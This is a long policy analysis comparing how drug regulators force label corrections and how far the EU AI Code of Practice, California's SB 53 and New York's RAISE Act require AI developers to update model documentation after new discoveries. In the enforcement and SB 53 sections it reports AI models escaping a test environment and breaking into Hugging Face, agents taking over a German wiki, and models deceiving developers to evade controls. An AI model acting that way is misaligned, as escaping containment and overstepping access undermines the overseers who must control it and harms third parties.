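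It also reports that companies had finished, or the FDA had released them from, 79.5% of voluntary studies dating from 2011 and 57.1% of those dating from 2014, slightly higher shares than for required studies of the same age. Companies may volunteer for the studies they expect to be easy, so these figures don't show that compulsion is useless. They do suggest that the legal requirement matters mainly because it gets a study onto the list, rather than because it makes companies complete the study faster.

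Voluntary studies are also harder to track. For drugs approved from 2009 to 2012, Wallach and colleagues found 27 voluntary commitments to run new trials whose progress the FDA was supposed to publish. For 12 of them, the FDA's databases had neither an up-to-date status nor a record that the trial had ended.

### Generic labels that nobody maintains

All these duties work best when one company sells the drug, receives the reports and controls the label. The maker of a generic drug doesn't control its label, which must match the brand-name drug's. If the maker learns of a new danger, it can tell the FDA, but it can't use the "changes being effected" procedure to warn doctors before the brand-name company does.

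Requiring generic makers to copy the brand's label makes sense while the brand's owner keeps that label up to date, because makers of the same pill shouldn't give different warnings. It fails when the owner stops selling the drug. The owner still has legal duties unless the FDA formally withdraws the approval, but it has no sales to protect and hears from fewer doctors. It therefore has little reason to maintain the label, which the companies now supplying the patients must still copy.

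In November 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic makers strengthen a warning as soon as they submitted the change, as brand companies can. Their labels would have differed from the brand's until the FDA reviewed the new wording. The agency withdrew the proposal in 2018.

The 2007 Act partly remedies this. If the brand is no longer on sale, the FDA can directly order generic makers to change their labels. It has used this power often, with 52 of the 70 orders going to generic makers. It issued ten orders on one day in May 2013 for medicines containing codeine or the related drug dihydrocodeine. Two orders that October went to a law firm acting as the US agent for a company in Bermuda. A company must answer the FDA's letters even after it stops selling a product, and the FDA may have issued some orders only because nobody replied.

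An FDA order to correct the drug's label depends on the agency noticing the problem, since no company both sells the drug and controls the master copy of the label. Such an order also covers only serious risks, so the FDA can't use it to update dosing advice that is outdated but not dangerous.

### Ranking the duties

Researchers haven't tested any of these duties in a randomised experiment, and the before-and-after study can't separate the effects of the 2007 Act's different parts. The ranking below is therefore based on how directly the evidence links each duty to better labels.

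| Duty | Best evidence that it improves labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Required studies | About half of completed studies led to label changes, in two separate counts | Most address risks that the FDA already suspected, and many take years |
| 2. FDA orders to change a label | Fixed periods of 75 days, against 14 months of talks over Vioxx; 70 orders so far | Nobody has measured the time saved, and the deadlines start only once the FDA acts |
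| 3. Fast reports of serious events | Prompt reports would have flagged telithromycin's liver risk about a year sooner, by one calculation | Doctors never report most reactions |
| 4. Company's power to warn first | It removes the wait for the FDA's review | It relies on a company wanting to warn |
| 5. Periodic reports | No direct evidence | Quarterly reports did not speed up the change to Vioxx's label |

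Required studies rank first, well ahead of FDA orders in second. Researchers can start from a complete list of required studies and count what happened to each one. The case for FDA orders rests largely on Vioxx and on the reasonable assumption that companies negotiate faster when the agency can impose its own wording.

Fast reports probably matter more than their third place suggests. They rank below orders because the telithromycin calculation assumed that every report arrived within 15 days of the injury, which the law can't ensure if doctors take months to contact the company. But the FDA often first suspects a risk because of reports, and without a suspicion it can't require a study or order a warning.

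## Whether anyone acts on an updated label

A corrected label protects patients only if doctors prescribe differently because of it. Researchers can check whether they do by comparing prescription records from insurers and health services before and after a warning.

### Measuring the effect of a warning

Comparing prescriptions before and after a warning can mislead, because use of the drug may already have been falling. The usual design is therefore an interrupted time series, which Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) explain in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*. Researchers fit a line to the months before the warning, extend it into the months afterwards, and compare it with what doctors actually prescribed. A common version is

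Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂X + β₃X(t − t₀)

Here Y is the amount of prescribing in month t, t₀ is the month of the warning, and X is 0 before the warning and 1 after it. The coefficient β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the warning, β₂ measures any sudden drop, and β₃ measures any change in the trend.

Suppose doctors start at 100 prescriptions per 1,000 patients and add one more each month. A warning comes after 24 months, with β₂ = −10 and β₃ = −2. A year later the old trend would have reached 136, but the actual figure is 136 − 10 − 24 = 102. The warning cut prescribing by a quarter, even though doctors prescribe slightly more than they did at the start. (The numbers are invented.)

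The main danger is that something else happens at the same time as the warning and changes how much the drug is used. Researchers can guard against this by also tracking use of a similar drug that received no warning. If use of both drugs falls, the warning probably isn't the cause. Researchers should also decide in advance whether they expect a sudden drop or a gradual one, since otherwise they may pick whichever shape best fits random variation.

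### New patients and existing patients

In March 2020 the FDA announced a boxed warning for the asthma drug montelukast, covering psychiatric effects such as depression and suicidal thoughts. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026) tracked US insurance claims from October 2017 to December 2022, with roughly 600,000 to 750,000 asthma patients in a typical month. Before the warning, about 5.8 of every 1,000 patients who weren't taking montelukast started it each month. Immediately after the warning, that rate fell by 1.7 per 1,000, or nearly 30%, and it stayed down.

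Total use changed much less. About 160 of every 1,000 patients were taking montelukast at the start of the study and 152 at the end, a fall of 5%. If the slight rise before the warning had continued, the figure would have reached about 172. The actual figure was 12% below that, but the earlier rise may have been due to chance. Most patients already on the drug seem to have stayed on it. They and their doctors may not have heard about the warning, or may have seen no reason to stop a drug that was causing no trouble. Doctors often prescribe montelukast after other treatments have failed, so some patients had few alternatives.

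The warning coincided with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which disrupted medical care. But use of other non-inhaled asthma drugs kept rising, so the pandemic probably doesn't explain the fall. The study covered only people with commercial insurance. It also can't show whether patients benefited, because the evidence that montelukast causes psychiatric effects is mixed.

### Switching to another drug with the same problem

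A warning can also move patients to a drug with similar risks. Georgi, Tesch and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of safety warnings for fluoroquinolones on prescribing behaviour*, studied 184,134 antibiotic prescriptions for chest and sinus infections in the German state of Saxony. Doctors there received three letters about two fluoroquinolone antibiotics, moxifloxacin and levofloxacin. The first, in February 2008, described liver failure and dangerous skin reactions with moxifloxacin but didn't restrict its use. The second, in January 2009, restricted its use for these infections to patients for whom other antibiotics were unsuitable or, in some cases, had failed. The third, in September 2012, placed similar restrictions on levofloxacin.

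Moxifloxacin's share of prescriptions for pneumonia fell from 28.8% in 2006 and 2007 to 12.6% in 2009 and 2010, a 56% fall after adjusting for differences between patients. The first moxifloxacin letter came between those periods, and the second came in the first month of the later period. A separate search for sudden changes found one in early 2008 and none in 2009. The levofloxacin letter preceded a fall of 31%.

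Part of the first fall was a switch to levofloxacin, whose share rose from 10.7% to 16.2%. The two drugs' combined share fell by 27%, from 39.5% to 28.8%, which is about half the percentage fall for moxifloxacin alone. Many other patients received cefuroxime, which German guidelines didn't recommend as the first choice either. Georgi and colleagues had no comparison drug, and moxifloxacin prescribing had begun to fall before the first letter, while European regulators were reviewing the drug.

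### A warning followed by a consent programme

Epoetin and darbepoetin treat anaemia caused by chemotherapy, but trials linked them to blood clots and earlier death in cancer patients. The FDA added a boxed warning in March 2007. Three years later it also required a programme in which patients learned of these risks before consenting to treatment. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2020) traces what happened in the health system for US military veterans.

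The share of the patients receiving epoetin fell from about 22% in 2005 to 1% in 2012, and the share receiving darbepoetin fell from 11% to 1%. Use was already falling before the boxed warning, probably because of trials published in 2003, so attributing the whole decline to the warning would overstate its effect. Hoque and colleagues estimate that the warning coincided with an extra drop of 4.3 percentage points for epoetin and 3.1 for darbepoetin.

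The consent programme brought no further drop in use, but by then hardly anyone was receiving the drugs. At the start of treatment, red cells made up an average of 30% of patients' blood by volume before the programme and 21% after it, so doctors were reserving the drugs for patients with more severe anaemia. This study also had no comparison drug.

Clots and deaths did not fall, which sounds like a failure but may only reflect the size of the study. In pooled trials, 7.5% of patients on these drugs had clots, compared with 4.9% of other patients. If use fell by 31 percentage points, the expected reduction is about

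0.31 × 2.6 ≈ 0.8 clots per 100 patients

A change that small is easily lost among the many clots that cancer itself causes.

Doctors in the veterans' system earn a fixed salary, while doctors elsewhere in the US can profit from the drugs they infuse. Use in 2012 was somewhat higher among privately insured patients, at 3.1% for epoetin and 2.6% for darbepoetin. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, stopped paying for the drugs when red cells exceeded 30% of the blood. Hoque and colleagues cite a study in which the boxed warning and this payment rule together were associated with a fall of 20.2 percentage points.

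### Varenicline and the cost of a mistaken warning

Doctors can respond strongly to a warning that overstates a risk, as they did with varenicline, a stop-smoking drug whose boxed warning the FDA later removed. The FDA issued a public health advisory about suicidal behaviour on February 1, 2008. In *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration*, Desai, Good and colleagues (2019) found that the number of veterans taking the drug fell by 68.7%, from 32,581 in the first quarter of 2008 to 10,182 a year later. Prescriptions under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, fell by 38.0%. The FDA did not add the boxed warning, its most serious kind, until July 2009, after most of the fall had happened. Use among veterans fell by another 18.5% over the following year.

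After newspaper reports and a hostile congressional hearing, the veterans' system repeated the warnings and required doctors to assess a patient's suicide risk before prescribing varenicline. Desai and colleagues think these measures explain why use fell further there than in Medicaid, though they couldn't separate the FDA's influence from that of the veterans' system.

The FDA required the EAGLES trial along with the boxed warning, and Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues (2016) report it in *Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch in smokers*. The trial ran from November 30, 2011, to January 13, 2015, at 140 centres in 16 countries, and randomly assigned 8,144 smokers to varenicline, bupropion (another stop-smoking drug), a nicotine patch or a placebo. About half had a psychiatric disorder. Neither the smokers nor their doctors knew who was getting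 which treatment. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, with another 12 weeks of follow-up.

The table shows the share of participants who had a moderate or severe psychiatric event (Anthenelli and colleagues) and the share who didn't smoke from week 9 to week 24 (FDA, 2016).

| Treatment | Events, no psychiatric disorder | Not smoking, no psychiatric disorder | Events, psychiatric disorder | Not smoking, psychiatric disorder |
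|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varenicline | 1.3% | 25% | 6.5% | 18% |
| Bupropion | 2.2% | 19% | 6.7% | 14% |
| Nicotine patch | 2.5% | 18% | 5.2% | 13% |
| Placebo | 2.4% | 11% | 4.9% | 8% |

Among people without a psychiatric disorder, those on varenicline had fewer events than those on placebo. Among people with a disorder, events were 1.6 percentage points more common on varenicline (95% confidence interval, 0.4 points less common to 3.6 more), so the trial did not rule out a modest increase in that group. It also excluded people whose condition was unstable or whom investigators judged to be at high risk of suicide. Only about 2,000 people in the trial took varenicline, so it could have missed a risk of one extra suicide per 2,000 patients. The companies that sold varenicline and bupropion paid for the trial, but consulted the FDA on its design.

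The Hospitalist reports that 10 of the FDA's advisers voted to remove the boxed warning, 4 to modify it and 5 to keep it. The FDA removed it on December 16, 2016, almost seven and a half years after requiring it. The agency described the risk as "lower than previously suspected" but still present, and kept an ordinary warning on the label. The FDA had been right to mention the risk but had made the warning too prominent.

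Use among veterans rose by 42.7% in the year after the trial was published. By the end of 2018 it had reached 18,909 patients a quarter, only 58% of the 2008 peak.

Desai and colleagues estimated the harm in the veterans' system. If use had stayed at its 2008 level until 2016, they calculate, 411,712 more patients would have received varenicline. They assumed that about 5 in 100 of these would have quit smoking for good who did not do so otherwise:

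411,712 × 0.0499 ≈ 20,544

They used a study of death rates among people who had quit smoking to estimate that 454 lives were lost. They concede that readers may find this estimate speculative. The number of extra patients may be too high, because the study counted people again each quarter they received the drug. A British study found no difference in deaths between varenicline and nicotine replacement over two years. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out non-fatal illness, and use might have kept growing after 2008. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because many veterans switched to nicotine replacement, and in EAGLES the nicotine patch worked less well than varenicline.

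### How typical these cases are

Most warnings change prescribing much less. Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, measured the effects of 24 advisories in Canada, Denmark, the UK and the US. They compared prescribing after each advisory with prescribing in a country that had issued no such advisory or in an earlier period. After the 20 advisories that didn't concern doses, prescriptions fell by an average of 5.8% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 10.9%). They fell by more than 10% after only five of the 20.

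A systematic review, *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing* (Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues, 2019), found larger effects. It reanalysed 40 studies of 25 British warnings. Prescribing fell by 34% when regulators restricted a drug's use and by 11% when they only asked doctors to be aware of a risk.

Morrow and colleagues' average is probably closer than a review's to the effect of an ordinary warning. They chose advisories by fixed rules, whereas a review can include only warnings that someone thought worth studying and published results on. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* notes that studies which ignore earlier trends may also overestimate the effect. But Morrow and colleagues left out advisories that coincided with other measures, so their average is a poor guide to the effect of a campaign like the one against varenicline.

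Their figure covers all prescriptions, so it should be compared with montelukast's 5% fall in total use, not the 30% fall in new use. By that measure, montelukast is typical, while moxifloxacin and varenicline are extreme.

Researchers know even less about whether warnings make patients healthier. Goedecke (2018) reviewed 153 studies of regulatory action. Only 27% looked at health outcomes, and few checked for unintended effects of the warning, such as switching to another drug. Weatherburn and colleagues found seven studies that measured outcomes. On average, the harm the warning was meant to prevent fell by 10%, and unintended harms rose by 7%.

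### What made a difference

Two British warnings about the same danger show the value of a specific instruction. Antipsychotic drugs raise the risk of stroke and death in older people with dementia. In March 2004 regulators wrote urgently to every prescriber, naming two of the drugs, telling doctors not to use them for behavioural symptoms, and asking for a review of patients already taking them. In March 2009 they extended the warning to all antipsychotics, but they mainly advised caution and published it in a bulletin with limited circulation.

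*Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* (Guthrie, Clark and colleagues, 2013) compared the effects of the 2004 letter and the 2009 bulletin in 87 Scottish practices. After the letter, the share of dementia patients on an antipsychotic immediately fell by 5.9 percentage points, and more patients stopped treatment. The bulletin caused no immediate fall, but use then declined slowly, from 18.4% to 13.5% over two years, because doctors started fewer patients on the drugs. The letter and the bulletin differed in both wording and delivery, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. Weatherburn and colleagues' review suggests that delivery matters too, since prescribing fell by 47% after letters sent directly to doctors and by 13% after bulletins.

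Other evidence for specific instructions is weaker. In Morrow and colleagues' study, prescribing fell by 11.1% after advisories with explicit prescribing advice and by 4.0% after the rest, but the difference could be due to chance. The German letters even suggest the opposite, because doctors responded to the one that described new dangers and not to the later one that told them what to do, though many had probably already stopped prescribing moxifloxacin by then.

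A warning is easier to act on when there is an alternative, but the alternative may be worse. Veterans could switch to nicotine patches and German patients to levofloxacin, while people with severe asthma had fewer choices. Georgi and colleagues want every warning to name suitable alternatives. This seems sensible, though none of these studies tested it.

Requiring a step before each prescription should work even on doctors who never read the warning. Use fell sharply when a suicide-risk check was required for varenicline and when Medicare refused to pay for anaemia drugs, but other measures were introduced at the same time in both cases. *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* reports that the FDA had programmes with such requirements for 51 drugs or drug classes by January 2021, and that little is known about whether they make drug use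 safer.

Repeated warnings have had mixed effects. Varenicline use fell further after its boxed warning, but the second moxifloxacin letter had no visible effect. Shanmugam and colleagues cite a similar case in the US, where fluoroquinolone prescribing fell after a warning about nerve damage but not after a later one about tears in the aorta. A repeated warning may need to tell doctors something new. Doctors also have many warnings to keep track of. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*, counted 626 drugs with a boxed warning and cite evidence that doctors often don't follow these warnings.

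### Who would act on a revised AI document

When a developer corrects a capability document, companies that build products on the model could switch off a tool, add a human check or choose another model. Outside testers could rerun their tests, regulators could ask the developer for stronger safeguards, and ordinary users could stop trusting the model with certain tasks. There appears to be no published study of whether any of these groups change what they do after such a correction.

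The drug studies suggest that companies choosing a model would respond more than companies already using one. A business that has spent months building on a model is much like a patient whose asthma is under control. It has a working product, and switching takes time and money. A revision that only reports a new error rate gives it little reason to act. A revision that names the affected uses and a setting that reduces the errors would be more like the 2004 letter.

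Developers can also change a default or block a use on their own servers, which protects customers who never read the document. For some abilities this is the only correction likely to help. If a model can work out where a photograph was taken, for example, the people at risk are those who post pictures online, and they may never have used the model or heard of its system card.

Overstating a danger could do harm here too. If a document exaggerates how often a model makes mistakes on medical questions, a clinic might choose a worse model or none, and nobody would record the patients the first model would have helped.

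Developers could measure these effects with an interrupted time series. They have daily records of how customers use each model, so they could compare use of an affected feature before and after a revision, with a similar model as a control. They would have to publish the revision separately from any fix to the model, because otherwise nobody could tell which of the two had changed customers' behaviour.

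## What AI developers must now update

Three sets of rules affect whether the developer of an advanced model must correct its documentation: the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. They differ most when someone discovers something new about a model that hasn't changed. The EU Code requires the developer to revise its Model Report if the discovery is serious enough, while the two state laws require a new public report only when the model is new or substantially modified.

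### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date. If a model has "systemic risk", meaning roughly that it is near the frontier and could cause large-scale harm, the developer must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A code of practice, prepared by independent experts and dated July 10, 2025, fills in the details (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

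Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires developers to monitor a model for as long as they offer it. They must gather information about its abilities, behaviours, effects and "affordances", such as the tools it can use. The Code lists 11 possible methods, including collecting user feedback, rewarding people who report faults, and watching public forums for patterns of use. Developers must consider these methods but don't have to use any particular one.

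The Code's rules on outside testers are firmer. Developers must give an "adequate number" of them free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, and to the version with the fewest safeguards, where testers are more likely to find an ability that safeguards block in the public version. Developers may not retaliate against testers who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days. A developer can skip these requirements for a model it judges to be about as safe as one it has already assessed.

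Measure 7.6 covers updates. A developer must revise its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples:

1. One of the conditions under which the developer had said its case would fail has come about.
2. The model's abilities, behaviours or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation.
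3. People's use of the model, or the products built on it, have changed materially or will do so.
4. The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
5. The developer's tests turn out to be a poor guide to real use, testing methods have improved materially, or something else suggests that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

The fifth example covers a missed ability. It doesn't matter whether the model has changed, only whether the assessment was wrong.

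Many discoveries would still fall short of the threshold. The Code covers large-scale risks, four of which every developer must consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Privacy is among the other risks to consider, so o3's skill at locating photographs might have counted, but GPT-5.4 Pro's proof about primitive sets almost certainly wouldn't. Developers must also build a safety margin into their case, partly because tests may not bring out everything a model can do. If a discovery falls within that margin, the developer can argue that its case still holds.

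### Deadlines and the six-monthly update

If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the update before releasing the change. If a discovery prompts the update instead, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish it. Measure 7.7 then gives the developer five business days to send the AI Office the new report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. But those five days start when the update is "confirmed", which the Code defines as having the company's own internal approvals. A developer could therefore spend months on its reassessment and still meet the five-day deadline.

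Every update must include a changelog with a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why, which is more than most system cards offer.

Developers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's abilities, behaviours and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed.

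The first exception fits poorly with the fifth trigger when someone discovers an ability the model had all along. Under a literal reading of the exception, no six-monthly update is due, because the model's abilities haven't changed. A regulator could reply that the Code, by its own terms, must be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing risk. In practice the fifth trigger would still require an update, since the exceptions apply only to the scheduled one.

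The exception matters more for abilities that nobody has found yet. A full reassessment every six months would make the developer try newer prompts and scaffolds on an old model. The exception removes that obligation if the model and its tools haven't changed. Developers must still run lighter tests throughout a model's life, but they choose what triggers them. The exception may rarely apply to a model behind a popular chatbot, because the developer keeps adding tools.

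Serious incidents have firmer deadlines. Under Measure 9.3, the developer must send a first report within:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights

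The countdown starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The developer must then send further reports at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

### Who signed, and what the public sees

The Code binds only companies that sign it, though other developers must still comply with the Act. Kroet (2025) counted 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Meta refused to sign. TechInformed noted that xAI had signed only the safety chapter and that the list contained no Chinese companies. Open-weight models are among the hardest to correct after release, and some of the most widely downloaded come from Meta and Chinese developers such as Alibaba, which the Code's update rules don't bind.

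The public sees little of a Model Report. Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish summaries of the report and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Developers can leave commercially sensitive material, and anything that would weaken their safeguards, out of these summaries. A company building a product on the model may therefore never learn that the AI Office has received a correction.

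### Enforcement up to December 2026

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

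On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the Office as very cooperative before August. The Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on models.

Most of the enforcement reported since then concerns incidents rather than out-of-date documents. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

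OpenAI later filed a serious incident report about agents that had taken over a German wiki. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed, so the event may not have met the Act's definition. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which helps in doubtful cases like this. But the Commission has not disclosed when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it on time.

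In October the Commission pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for answers about their models' risks, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Lawyers were by then disputing how far the Act reaches in such cases, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their risk assessments in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The question about risk assessments comes closest to testing the update rules, because a serious incident is one of the five triggers for revising a Model Report. On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal probes could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies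 as probes loom*.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.

The main public document is a transparency report, which a developer must publish when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A system card can serve as the report. The report must cover basics such as intended uses, and large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers largely decide for themselves what counts as a substantial modification, because the law only requires them to describe in their published safety frameworks how they decide.

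Nothing in this duty applies to a discovery about an unchanged model. The other duties don't fill the gap:

- **Safety framework.** Large developers must review it yearly and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. The framework describes the developer's procedures, not what a particular model can do.
- **Risks from internal use.** Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.
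- **Critical safety incidents.** Developers must report these within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definition of an incident is narrow and excludes a research paper showing that a model could cause a catastrophe. Three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single event.

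Two other provisions might help. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception should protect a developer that honestly missed an ability. A developer that repeated the old claim after seeing proof that it was wrong would find the exception harder to invoke, but it is unclear whether leaving an old system card online counts as repeating the claim. The law also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer that promises in its framework to correct a system card after a major discovery would violate the law by failing to do so.

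Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue. The EU's 3% penalty would be $300 million.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the amended act and California's SB 53 require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, and define catastrophic risk the same way. So New York, like California, won't require a new transparency report when someone discovers something new about an unchanged model.

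New York's RAISE Act adds a dedicated oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. It also requires developers to file disclosures, as Davis Polk notes. Developers will have less time to report incidents than in California, but the countdown may start later. The governor's memo on the agreed changes, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows developers 72 hours after they determine that a critical safety incident has occurred, while California allows 15 days after they discover one. A company that takes three weeks to decide whether an event qualifies could therefore miss California's deadline and still meet New York's.

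### One discovery under each law

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU Code releases its best model on February 1, 2027. Its system card and Model Report both rate the model as unable to write working attacks on the software that controls water plants. On June 1, outside researchers publish a scaffold that lets the same model write such attacks reliably. The developer has not retrained the model or given it new tools, and nobody has used the attacks.

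| Rules | What the developer must do | By when | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Reassess the risk and update the Model Report | A "reasonable" time, then five business days after internal approval | The AI Office, and the public only if a summary is needed to manage the risk |
| SB 53 | No new transparency report; perhaps a mention in its next summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
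| RAISE Act | No new transparency report | No deadline | The public sees nothing new |

If the developer takes six weeks to reassess the model and approves the update on July 13, the AI Office must receive it by July 20. The developer may have known about the problem well before June, because it could have asked the researchers to hold back their findings for up to 30 business days, or six weeks.

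In the US, the discovery itself doesn't require the developer to publish a report, but its response could. If the developer retrains the model to refuse such requests and treats this as a substantial modification, California and New York both require it to publish a new transparency report. If it does nothing, it can leave the old system card as it is. A developer that wants to avoid publicity therefore has a small incentive to leave the model alone or to classify the fix as minor.

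Suppose that on June 10 a criminal uses the scaffold to permanently disable a water plant, and on June 12 the developer learns that its model was involved. The first EU report is due by June 14. California would probably not require a report, even if the damage exceeded $1 billion, because a person was directing the model. For cyberattacks, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as conduct by the model "with no meaningful human oversight".

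A drug company would have had to start revising its label on June 1, even if there had been no criminal. If the FDA sent its first letter that day and went on to order a safety change, the fixed periods would end on August 15, and doctors would see the result.

### How the duties compare with medicine

| AI duty | Closest medical duty | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release (EU Code) | Spontaneous reports, and the FDA's searches of medical records | A developer can study its users' conversations directly, but chooses its own methods |
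| Updating the Model Report after a discovery (EU Code) | Revising an inaccurate label | Doctors can read the label, while the Model Report goes to the AI Office |
| Six-monthly update (EU Code) | Periodic benefit-risk reports in the EU, six-monthly at first | An unchanged drug still needs a report, but an unchanged model may not |
| Incident reports within 2 to 15 days (EU Code), 15 days (SB 53) or 72 hours (RAISE Act) | 15-day reports of serious unlisted side effects | One patient's reaction is enough for a drug report, while the state laws mostly cover disasters |
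| Transparency report for a new or modified model (SB 53, RAISE Act) | The label of a new or reformulated drug | The drug label must also change when knowledge does |
| Three-monthly summaries of risk from internal use (SB 53) | Quarterly US reports in a drug's first three years | The summaries cover only the developer's own use of its models |
| Corrective measures that the Commission can demand | FDA orders to change a label | The FDA's procedure has fixed periods and produces public wording |
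| None | Studies that the FDA requires a company to run | The Commission can test a model itself, and outside testers choose their own questions |

The six-monthly exception for unchanged products would make no sense in medicine, because it would exempt nearly every drug. Regulators want periodic reports because knowledge about a drug changes even when the drug does not.

The last row is the most important gap, because required studies are the medical duty with the best evidence behind it. An AI version would let the AI Office name a suspected ability, such as attacking control software, and require the developer to spend a set amount of effort looking for it and report the result by a fixed date.

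### Proposals to copy the FDA

Researchers proposed stronger duties before any of these laws existed. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in *Safe before sale* (2023) that regulators should oversee foundation models (large general-purpose models) much as the FDA oversees drugs and medical devices. Developers would have to prove safety at set points before release, and regulators would have direct access to the evidence. Evaluation would continue after release, and fees on industry would help pay for it.

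The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, was more cautious in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It attributed the FDA's power mainly to its control over market entry, because a company that can't sell without evidence has a strong reason to produce it. The agency's influence weakens once a drug is on sale. AI Now also thought the FDA's approach would be difficult to apply to general-purpose AI, which has no fixed list of uses.

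Lawmakers have since adopted the reporting and monitoring requirements but not the approval requirement. The Commission's new powers to evaluate models and restrict access come closer to the 2023 proposal. They let the Commission stop a sale, but developers don't have to wait for its approval before selling the way drug companies must wait for the FDA's.

The dispute has therefore moved towards verification. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and two other groups point out that the most demanding EU duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including evaluation results. Without that capacity, the AI Office may be unable to tell whether a model hasn't changed or its developer hasn't checked for changes.

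### The objection to fixed intervals

CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology firms, complained in July 2025 that the Code put a disproportionate burden on developers, and Meta claimed that it restricts innovation, according to Kroet. The objection about burden is particularly strong against fixed-interval reports, which are due regardless of risk. A developer with a harmless, stable model does the same paperwork as one whose model has just become dangerous, and staff who write routine reports have less time for testing.

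The Code's three exceptions already allow for much of this. European drug regulators made a similar compromise in 2012, when they began basing the frequency of periodic reports on what is known about each medicine and exempted most generics.

Fixed review dates are worth keeping because a duty to update after an event works only if somebody notices the event. A developer that doesn't look for new abilities will have no grounds for an update. A fixed date also limits the delay. If problems arise at random times, the next review comes three months later on average when reviews are six-monthly, and six months later when they are yearly. For a model sold for one year, those delays are a quarter and a half of its time on sale.

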